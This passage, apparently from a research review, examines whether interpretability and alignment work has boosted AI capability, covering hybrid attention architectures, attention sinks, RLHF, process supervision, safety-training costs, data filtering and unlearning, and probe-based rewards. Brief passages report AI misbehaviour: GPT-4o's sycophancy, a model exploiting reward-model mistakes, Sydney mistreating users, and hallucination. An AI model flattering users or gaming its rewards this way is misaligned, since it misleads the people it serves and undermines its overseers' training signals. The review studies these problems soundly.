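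Arora and colleagues then used this diagnosis to design new hybrids. They added attention in three layers to a simple convolutional model, which mixes nearby and distant tokens in a fixed pattern. Some versions applied attention only to selected tokens. The table gives perplexities for models with about 360 million weights.

| Model | All text | Rare pairs already seen |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in every layer | 9.44 | 1.98 |
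| Convolutions only | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| Attention for random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| Attention for tokens that had appeared before | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| Attention for tokens the model learned to select | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| Attention for all tokens | 8.59 | 1.95 |

Applying attention to repeated tokens nearly matched the full Transformer, while applying it to random tokens made the model worse, so the recall diagnosis was useful for design as well as explanation. A version with full attention in three layers performed best and needed 18% less computation than the Transformer. Building that version doesn't require knowing which tokens need recall, and a developer could have found it by trial and error.

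### The delta rule and Kimi Linear

Many newer hybrids use linear attention, which drops the softmax so that the model can add each key and value to one fixed-size matrix S:

S ← S + kvᵀ

To read from memory, the model computes Sᵀq. Repeated keys cause trouble. If a text first pairs a key with 3 and later with 5, and the key has length 1, the memory returns 8. The delta rule first removes what S already holds under that key:

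S ← S − βk(kᵀS) + βkvᵀ

With β set to 1, the memory now returns 5. Gated DeltaNet combines this rule with a gate that makes old information fade. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses a variant called Kimi Delta Attention, in which each channel of the memory fades at its own rate.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) reports that the recall gap motivated some hybrids and DeltaNet, an earlier architecture built around the delta rule. The rule dates from 1960, and researchers applied it to linear attention in 2021, before Olsson and colleagues' paper. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear are connected to the recall problem through DeltaNet, but this is weaker evidence of influence than H3's designers gave for their own work.

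Lindqvist and Orvieto mainly used recall tests to describe these architectures. They trained models with about 340 million weights and found that Kimi Delta Attention slightly beat softmax attention on most tokens. On rare pairs, its loss was 0.12 higher, and the difference grew to 0.33 when the earlier occurrence was at least 512 tokens back. A difference of 0.33 means the model gave the correct token about 28% less probability on average.

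Fixed-size memory only partly explained the linear models' poor recall, since a single DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs when trained directly on the task. Ordinary text apparently gives linear models too little practice at recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from long context. Using both methods for the last fifth of training closed the gap with a normally trained softmax model at long distances, but slightly worsened general language modelling. By then, researchers had used the recall test to guide changes to training data and loss as well as architecture.

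### Why hybrids keep some full attention

A fixed-size state cannot store every token of an unlimited text separately, but an attention layer can look back at any token it has kept. A model can therefore use a few attention layers for exact recall and layers that need less compute for most other processing. Across 72 models with 340 million or 1.3 billion weights, language modelling performance changed little with the ratio of linear to full attention layers, but recall improved considerably with more full attention.

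Qwen3-Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 36 linear layers and 12 attention layers. Only the attention layers keep a growing store of keys and values, so the store is about a quarter of the size it would be if all 48 layers were of this kind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has a smaller proportion of attention layers, with 6 alongside 23 state space layers.

The linear layers also take part in recall. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0 a dictionary of eight pairs and asked for the value of one key. When they cut off the later layers of a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, it could not find answers until they restored a particular attention layer. They then ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of the linear layers just before that attention layer from the first prompt into the second.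 In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question, because the linear layers had built the query that the attention layer looked up.

This interpretability research studies an architecture already in wide use. Zeng and colleagues point out that it is relevant to which linear layers developers can remove or redesign without breaking recall, so it could contribute to the next round of architectures.

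### The 2023 forecast and how much credit induction heads deserve

AI safety researchers noticed H3 quickly. In 2023, the forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 and Hyena as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of this example. One commenter, who had taken part in the discussion behind Hobbhahn and Chan's essay, replied that earlier capability papers had also credited interpretability and that none had contributed to leading models. The commenter argued that methods that build extra structure into networks usually lose their advantage as models grow.

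The forecast has held up for pure versions of H3 and Hyena, but not for hybrids. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-H, the predecessor of Nemotron 3, among the models that mix full attention with linear or state space layers. The largest Qwen3.5 model it examines has 397 billion weights. The companies behind the strongest closed models do not publish their layer designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are hybrids.

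Research on induction heads contributed only a small part to these architectures. As Arora and colleagues recount, researchers were building networks for associative recall in 1969, and by 2016 they had tested several recurrent networks on a task very similar to H3's. State space models, linear attention and the delta rule came from other work. The H3 paper states that combining state space layers with attention was not a new idea.

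Olsson and colleagues added a reason to think that a small recall task would predict performance on real language. That probably led architecture researchers to notice the problem sooner. But anyone who compared two models' losses token by token could have found the gap that Arora and colleagues measured, without knowing that induction heads exist. Architecture researchers would also have had the same components for closing it.

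Some commenters on the forum post were more worried by the general pattern than by H3. One argued that far more papers had used interpretability for capability than for alignment, and blamed exploratory work like Anthropic's. The commenter reasoned that capability is easier to improve, so a broad search mostly produces capability gains. They recommended studying models' values instead, citing the example of changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

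Others replied that exploratory work aims at a general understanding of models, so it is unfair to judge it by how many alignment methods it has already produced. It may also uncover problems that a narrower project would miss. Another reply was that findings can be easier to apply to capabilities without helping capabilities more than alignment. If developers already have many ways to improve capability, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard alignment problem could be very valuable. H3 fits this reply fairly well, since developers had several other ways to build efficient hybrid models.

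### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first few in a text, that receive a lot of attention even though they have little to do with the text being predicted. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named and explained them in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to make chatbots work in very long conversations. A developer can save memory by keeping only the most recent keys and values, but when the open model Llama-2-13B kept only those for the latest 1,024 tokens, its perplexity rose to 5,158. When it kept those for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

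Xiao and colleagues traced the problem to the softmax, whose weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. Suppose the first token scores 5 and nine irrelevant tokens each score 0. The first token gets 94% of the weight and each of the others gets 0.6%. If the developer deletes the first token, each of the others gets 11%, and a head that was contributing almost nothing now adds a mixture of irrelevant information.

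Keeping the first four tokens let existing models process up to 4 million tokens without further training, up to 22 times as fast as the only other method that worked. Xiao and colleagues also trained models with 160 million weights, putting a special token at the start of every training text. These models needed only that token to remain stable on long texts, whereas an ordinary model needed several initial tokens. The analysis clearly led to a better system, but it shouldn't be counted as spillover from alignment, because the researchers wanted cheaper deployment from the start.

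### Gated attention

Removing the sinks altogether turned out to be possible with a small change to attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Here X is the layer's input, W is a matrix of trainable weights, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. When a head has nothing useful to add, the layer can now reduce that head's output to almost zero, so the head no longer needs a sink.

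Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, compared over 30 model variants. In a model with 15 billion weights, the best gate cut the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. They also trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 3.5 trillion tokens, keeping the number of weights the same in each version.

| Test | Without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.18 | 6.13 |
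| MMLU, general knowledge | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| HumanEval, programming | 34.2 | 37.8 |

The gains are small but consistent. The gate also made training more stable. When a deeper model was trained on 1 trillion tokens at a higher learning rate, the ordinary version diverged, while the gated version trained successfully and reached a lower perplexity than either version had at the lower rate. The largest difference appeared on a long-context test, after the researchers extended the models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens to texts of 128,000 tokens. The gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7.

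Knowledge of attention sinks did not lead directly to this design. Older recurrent networks had gates, and quantisation researchers had already used them to remove outliers from attention. Qiu and colleagues set out to study gating and found its effect on sinks when they analysed why it worked.

Their results also suggest that most of the improvement in perplexity comes from something other than reducing attention sinks. In the 15-billion-weight model, gating the values before attention combines them gave 78% of the best gate's improvement but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. After training at a length of 32,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary models scored almost the same on the long-context test at that length, so sinks may do little harm at lengths a model has trained on. The analysis was most useful for explaining the gated model's advantage on longer texts.

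Gated attention has since reached large models. Su and colleagues report that the full attention layers in Qwen3.5 have output gates, so the architecture combines gated attention with a linear layer derived from the delta rule.

### Has interpretability already improved models?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues that interpretability research has improved models. He credits work on induction heads with leading to better state space models, including H3. His other examples include a 2013 method for analysing image classifiers, techniques for steering language models, and "register" tokens, which improved vision models. He also says the study of outliers and attention sinks has led to many fundamental improvements. Potts defines interpretability broadly, including even informal analysis of how networks behave.

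The claim is correct under that broad definition. Xiao and colleagues used an explanation of attention sinks to build a better system, and Fu and colleagues used findings about induction heads to choose what H3 should do. But Potts's wording is too strong when the finding was only one of several influences, as with H3, or when the explanation came after the design, as with gated attention.

The definition matters even more for estimating spillover. Of the improvements examined here, H3 and Hyena have the clearest connection to alignment work. Xiao and colleagues were trying to make streaming efficient, while Qiu and colleagues were trying to improve attention layers. Restricting safety-motivated interpretability would not have stopped either project, because developers analyse their own models whenever they expect the analysis to help.

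Potts is less positive about safety. The essay describes a 2025 episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users too readily. As far as the public knows, people detected this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and its system prompt, without help from mechanistic interpretability. Potts could not yet point to a case in which interpretability had made a model safer. If that was right in 2025, interpretability's differential effect up to then was poor despite its small spillover, because its benefit to safety was also small.

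## Experiments on alignment training and what it does to capability

Alignment training changes a model's weights, so researchers can measure its effect by testing the model before and after. The results vary widely. Training GPT-3 on human preferences made human judges like its answers much more, but somewhat lowered its accuracy on standard tests. One way of teaching a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests halved its reasoning score, while removing a dangerous subject from the training data seems to harm other abilities little. These experiments mostly concern optimisation in the wide sense, because they change the reward or the data, not the optimiser.

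### Human feedback from 2017 to InstructGPT

The reward model in RLHF, r, learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt and gives each answer a score. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the reward model's loss is

−log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. A preferred answer that scores 2 points higher corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would choose it.

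The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. It tries to raise the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

π(y) is the probability the model now gives its answer, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

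Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback on video games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons of its behaviour, which took less than an hour to make. The backflip was both the intended behaviour and the capability being trained, so the experiment could not reveal a trade-off between alignment and capability.

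Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage recovered much but not all of this loss.

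InstructGPT therefore had an alignment tax, if the term means a drop in test scores. However, the people comparing answers judged that the training improved them more than a hundredfold increase in size did, and it took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. Other researchers later looked for ways to reduce the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a comparison of several methods in which model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, worked best but still left a slight loss.

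### Whether RLHF sped up AI

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends RLHF research as a foundation for harder problems. More ambitious alignment proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also require a model to learn from expensive human evaluations. Researchers could learn more about how RLHF fails once they had a working system to study. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

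The main evidence against this estimate is ChatGPT's success. One commenter estimated that it added about $10 billion to AI investment and brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. By that reckoning, RLHF brought advanced AI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's figure for his own work.

Christiano estimated the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. He thought imitation learning would have produced a similar product, and that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. The commenter replied by citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. Sydney behaved so badly towards users that the commenter considered it commercially unviable. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, because Sydney repeated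 itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF, since outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained it. But it shows why average test scores may understate the commercial value of alignment training. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares about its worst answers, and RLHF might improve those much more than typical ones.

The commenter also complained that some people had defended RLHF research by saying it might not otherwise happen, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its commercial use was inevitable. Christiano replied that developing RLHF earlier let alignment researchers move on to the next problem sooner. He conceded that much of the follow-up work did not succeed until models were larger than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited and worked on other things.

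### Process supervision and the negative tax

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem through faulty reasoning, and rewarding only the answer encourages this. Process supervision instead rewards each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using models fine-tuned from GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or unclear, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, and lowering one probability to 0.1 cuts the score to 0.06.

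The researchers generated many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78% of a set of 500 problems from MATH, a test of competition mathematics. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the reward model trained with process supervision chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision. Process supervision did better with every amount of data they tried.

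OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* announced the results and described them as a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain". A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title objected that the experiments tested only capability and argued for the safety benefit by analogy. The objection is sound, because Lightman and colleagues counted correct final answers and deliberately did not use their reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They do cite an earlier study of school mathematics that measured both effects. In that study, process supervision reduced faulty reasoning behind correct answers, and the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance, so the tax was close to zero.

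Process supervision did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason by rewarding correct final answers and putting the reasoning in the required format. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracted the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 solutions were correct and earned a reward of 1, while the others earned 0, the correct ones got a value of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then made the model more likely to produce solutions like the correct ones. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

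DeepSeek had tried process rewards early in the project but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether it was correct, and the model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Most reinforcement learning for reasoning now uses final-answer rewards, according to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

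Process reward models still have other uses. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them central to choosing among a model's solutions and working out which steps deserve credit. It also trains a model to judge steps better by rewarding it only for judging final answers correctly. *VeriGate* (2026) is designed to add step-by-step feedback to GRPO while keeping the reliability of checking the answer.

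OpenAI had hoped that a negative tax would encourage developers to adopt process supervision. But developers compare a method with the best alternative, and that alternative improved. Process supervision was better at picking solutions than a reward model trained on final answers, but that did not mean it would beat large-scale reinforcement learning on problems that a computer could check. The move to reinforcement learning also removed part of the safety benefit, because DeepSeek placed no constraint on how R1-Zero reasoned, and the model often mixed languages. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, its reasoning became easier to read but its performance fell slightly, which amounts to a small positive tax.

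DeepSeek still used human-preference methods in the final stage of training R1, the released model. That stage combined further reasoning practice with rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The table compares scores before and after it.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, preferred answers | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 78.1 | 79.8 |
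| LiveCodeBench, programming | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, science | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| C-SimpleQA, factual questions in Chinese | 66.9 | 63.7 |

Preference scores rose sharply, while most reasoning scores barely changed. The model was also being trained on reasoning, so these results cannot show whether preference training alone would have lowered its reasoning scores. DeepSeek used the preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked teaching the model to exploit them.

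### The safety tax on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the tax by adding safety training to a finished reasoning model, s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The DirectRefusal dataset had the same short piece of reasoning before every refusal, while the SafeChain dataset had long reasoning written by another model. The reasoning score is an average over two maths tests and a science test, and the harmful score is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

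| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. The loss is too large to be chance, since the model solved 214 fewer of the 500 problems on one of the maths tests. SafeChain harmed reasoning less but also prevented fewer harmful answers. The trade-off was not consistent, though. On another 32-billion-weight model, SafeChain lowered the science score by 8 points while the harmful score rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

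The SafeChain paper reported that training on its data improved safety and even raised some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this, but they noticed that training on SafeChain lowered the science test score by only 1 point for a model related to the one that wrote the data. They suspected that safety examples reduce capability less when they resemble what the model would already write.

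*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) supports this. It compared SafeChain with safety examples the model wrote itself, and with a method that corrects the model word by word as it writes new answers. Averaged over five model configurations, the self-written examples gave better safety and reasoning than SafeChain, and the word-by-word method was better still on both. Part of the tax therefore comes from imitating another model's text, and developers can avoid that part without giving up any safety. The best length for the examples is less clear. DirectRefusal's short reasoning did the most damage in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

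Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, kept the DirectRefusal data and changed how much of the model could move. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to them:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can have, and α scales the change. Ordinary training on the refusals had changed the weights in dozens of such directions. A rank of 1 was enough to make models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights about as safe as ordinary training did, while keeping their scores on maths, science and programming close to the originals. A few scores fell slightly, and the 7-billion-weight model improved slightly.

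If so, most of the tax that Huang and colleagues measured came from unnecessary changes to the weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test deliberate attempts to bypass the refusals, so the safety they preserved may be shallow. LoRA also did not help when they applied it to a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. They argue that reasoning can tolerate a small disturbance because it depends on many directions in the weights, whereas following instructions depends on fewer. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), however, recommends LoRA for general language models as well.

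Another remedy works on the gradients, which makes it relevant to optimisation in the narrow sense. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train a model on safety and reasoning together and compute a gradient for each, gₛ and gᵣ. If the two conflict, meaning that their product gₛ·gᵣ is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then replaces the safety gradient with

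gₛ − (gₛ·gᵣ/‖gᵣ‖²)gᵣ

For example, if gᵣ is (1, 0) and gₛ is (−3, 4), the new safety gradient is (0, 4). It no longer undoes the reasoning step, but its length falls from 5 to 4, so safety improves more slowly. Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights.

Their claim that this eliminates the tax is exactly true only for very small steps. The model also practises reasoning problems throughout, which could protect its scores even without the correction. Sun and colleagues define the tax as zero whenever reasoning improves, so their measure could not detect a spillover.

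The capability lost to alignment training also depends on the task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs and tested it on three narrow tasks. The model's score for extracting information from text stayed within 5 points of its original level, and its ability to produce structured data declined only a little. It became much worse at routing requests, a difference that an average across the three tasks would have hidden.

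Alignment training can reduce the variety of a model's answers, which accuracy scores can miss. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that aligned models tend to repeat the same answer, which makes it harder to judge their confidence by comparing several answers. All the answers had essentially the same meaning for 4% of questions with one training recipe and 0.5% with another. Less variety could also slow later reinforcement learning, because GRPO provides no training signal from a problem when every solution earns the same reward.

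### Filtering, unlearning and adversarial training

Some alignment methods aim to remove one dangerous ability without affecting others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by filtering the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained terms related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. They measured safety with WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge that could contribute to biological weapons, and capability with tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

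The filtered models scored no better than chance on a version of WMDP-Bio that prevents guessing from the list of options. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. A two-stage version of the filter used less than 1% of the training computation. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of threat-related text. But they could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it.

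Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Training on unfiltered data could have matched the largest token-filtered model's performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered out, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models performed near chance on medical exams but showed no noticeable loss on tests of biology, other sciences or the humanities.

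Filtering is therefore the best current candidate for a method that is separable in effect, though it sometimes slightly reduces performance on neighbouring subjects. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text, stricter filters made their models worse at medicine, as intended, but also somewhat worse on biology text. Removing tokens did less harm to biology than removing whole documents, for the same reduction in medicine. Nobody has published a comparable test on a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues kept the amount of training the same by repeating some of the remaining text, which might be a greater drawback for a developer who is short of good data.

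Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. A typical method trains the model to fail on a "forget" set of dangerous text while behaving as before on a "retain" set of ordinary text. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) tested several methods on two models with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. It found a clear trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general knowledge, although its own method balanced the two better than the others. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports reducing accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions to near chance while preserving more general knowledge than aggressive methods.

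The larger problem with unlearning is that it often does not last. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. They also combined it with latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for changes to the activations that produce harmful answers and the model learns to resist them. Both versions had about as little effect on general ability as filtering did, but further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the protection. O'Brien and colleagues left out a more aggressive form of adversarial training, partly because in earlier tests it had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated skills.

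### What a model's scores leave out

Because these experiments compare versions of one developer's model, they cannot measure what other developers learn from the method. InstructGPT lost accuracy on public tests in 2022, and no test of its abilities could have shown that its training procedure would later help to raise capability. DeepSeek created GRPO as a simpler version of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. GRPO kept the penalty for drifting from an earlier model, but for R1-Zero DeepSeek replaced the human-preference reward with a check on the final answer. Alignment researchers deserve only part of the credit for this gain, since PPO came from general research on reinforcement learning.

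Data and software spread in the same way. OpenAI publicly released its 800,000 step labels, and three years later *LeanPRM* (2026) used them to train a comparison model that checks mathematical proofs. Christiano recalls that OpenAI had to build substantial infrastructure for working with language models in order to do early RLHF on them. He thought there was a stronger case that safety researchers did harm by helping to train language models than that RLHF itself did harm.

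Alignment methods that leave a model's general ability unchanged can also be useful for improving capability. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that splits activations into separate features, and then trained small classifiers to label tokens with little computation. A developer could train similar classifiers to find the most useful tokens instead of the most dangerous ones. Sun and colleagues' gradient correction would work equally well for teaching a model to program without making it worse at mathematics. DirectRefusal, which reduced capability more than any other method here, is much less useful to a capability developer because it consists of harmful questions and refusals.

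## Experiments that use a model's internals as a training signal

Developers can use readings of a model's activations to train it. Many of the tools that take these readings come from research on monitoring and explaining models. By 2026 researchers had used these tools both to suppress unwanted behaviour and to raise scores in mathematics and programming. These experiments concern optimisation in the wide sense, because they change the reward, the data or the activations during training without changing the optimiser.

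### From reading a model to training it

Much of this work starts with a probe, or small classifier. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, a simple linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and σ turns w·h + b into a probability, p. If the labels mark statements as true or false, p might be the estimated probability that a new statement is false. If w·h + b is 1, p is 0.73.

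A developer can use the score as a filter, by removing training examples with a high p. Kowal and colleagues did something similar when they ranked conversations along a direction in a model's activations. The score can also become part of the reward in reinforcement learning:

R = R_task + λ(1 − p)

If λ is 0.5 and the task reward for a correct answer is 1, a correct answer with a p of 0.2 gets a total reward of 1.4 and one with a p of 0.8 gets 1.1, so training favours the answer with the lower p.

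A steering vector changes the activations directly. Researchers average the activations over answers that show a trait and subtract the average over answers that don't:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

These formulas work for any label. If a developer labels solutions as right or wrong instead of harmless or harmful, the same kind of probe becomes a reward for capability. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a study in which a linear probe predicted reward nearly as well as a full reward model. *HSRM* (2026) describes a verifier with only 2 million weights that checks a model's reasoning using the model's activations at the end of each step.

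### Goodfire's intentional design

The interpretability company Goodfire wants to control what a model learns from each training example, an aim it calls "intentional design". According to its 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, developers now work mostly by guesswork, training a model, testing it, adjusting the data and trying again.

The essay's example is a text that solves simple maths problems in the speech of a pirate. Training on many such texts would teach a model both arithmetic and pirate talk. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that people can often label. For feature j, it calculates

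c_j = average over tokens of a_j(f_j·g)

Here f_j is the feature's direction, a_j is how active the feature is at a token, and g is the gradient at that point in the model. If c_j is far from zero, training on the text would push strongly on that feature. In the example, some of these features concern calculation, others concern pirate speech, and one responds to sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the arithmetic and discard the rest. According to the essay, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, but other algorithms succeed.

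Goodfire expects that this approach could make training follow a developer's values more closely and let models learn from fewer examples by getting more out of written feedback. Learning from fewer examples is a capability gain, so intentional design is not separable in content even as Goodfire describes it. The company says it is not trying to build a general superintelligence and wants to speed up alignment methods that might work on larger models.

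Goodfire's main early example is an experiment on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion weights, using about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not. One probe learned to find claims in the text, and another learned to estimate whether each claim was false.

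When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma reconsidered it separately and chose to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections, using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. The reward was a product:

R = legibility × relevance × p

Here p is the estimated probability that the response handled the false claim properly. The original model judged legibility and relevance, so an accurate but unreadable correction received little reward.

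Goodfire's headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations. This is for a system that writes 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and uses the probes to choose the best. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text improve the rest of the answer | 35 |
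| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

Running the trained model without the probes would give a user only the first 10 points. The untrained model, with the same monitoring and with corrections placed in its answers, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the headline reduction did not require training on the probes' scores.

The effect on general capability was small. On nine of ten standard tests, the trained model scored within 1 point of the original. On the tenth, a general knowledge test called MMLU, its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this drop is probably not noise, and it amounts to a modest alignment tax. The model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less.

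Computing rewards with the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes also did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own written ratings at choosing among 256 candidate corrections, so Gemma's activations contained information that its written ratings did not reflect.

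Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, and its own staff ran the experiment. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers with the same prompts and tools, so a systematic error by Gemini could affect both. Goodfire's researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk. The study that *Right Makes Might* cites supports the underlying idea that activations contain information about correctness, but it did not test the hallucination result.

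### Persona vectors

Outside researchers have tested persona vectors, one of the methods that inspired Goodfire. Researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 as steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, hallucination and "evil". Researchers can extract one automatically from a written description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

Developers can subtract a persona vector whenever the finished model runs. The Anthropic researchers also proposed adding it during training and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights do not have to change to produce it. Suppose some training data would normally shift a model by 3 units towards hallucination. If the vector supplies 2.5 of those units, the weights have to supply only the other 0.5, and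 only that shift remains when the developer removes the vector.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested this on a model learning new facts. They wrote 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, and turned each into 20 short conversations. Ordinary training on these conversations also made the model hallucinate, or make things up, more often. The table shows how well the model knew the new facts when Chen and Arditi steered it just enough to return hallucination to its original level.

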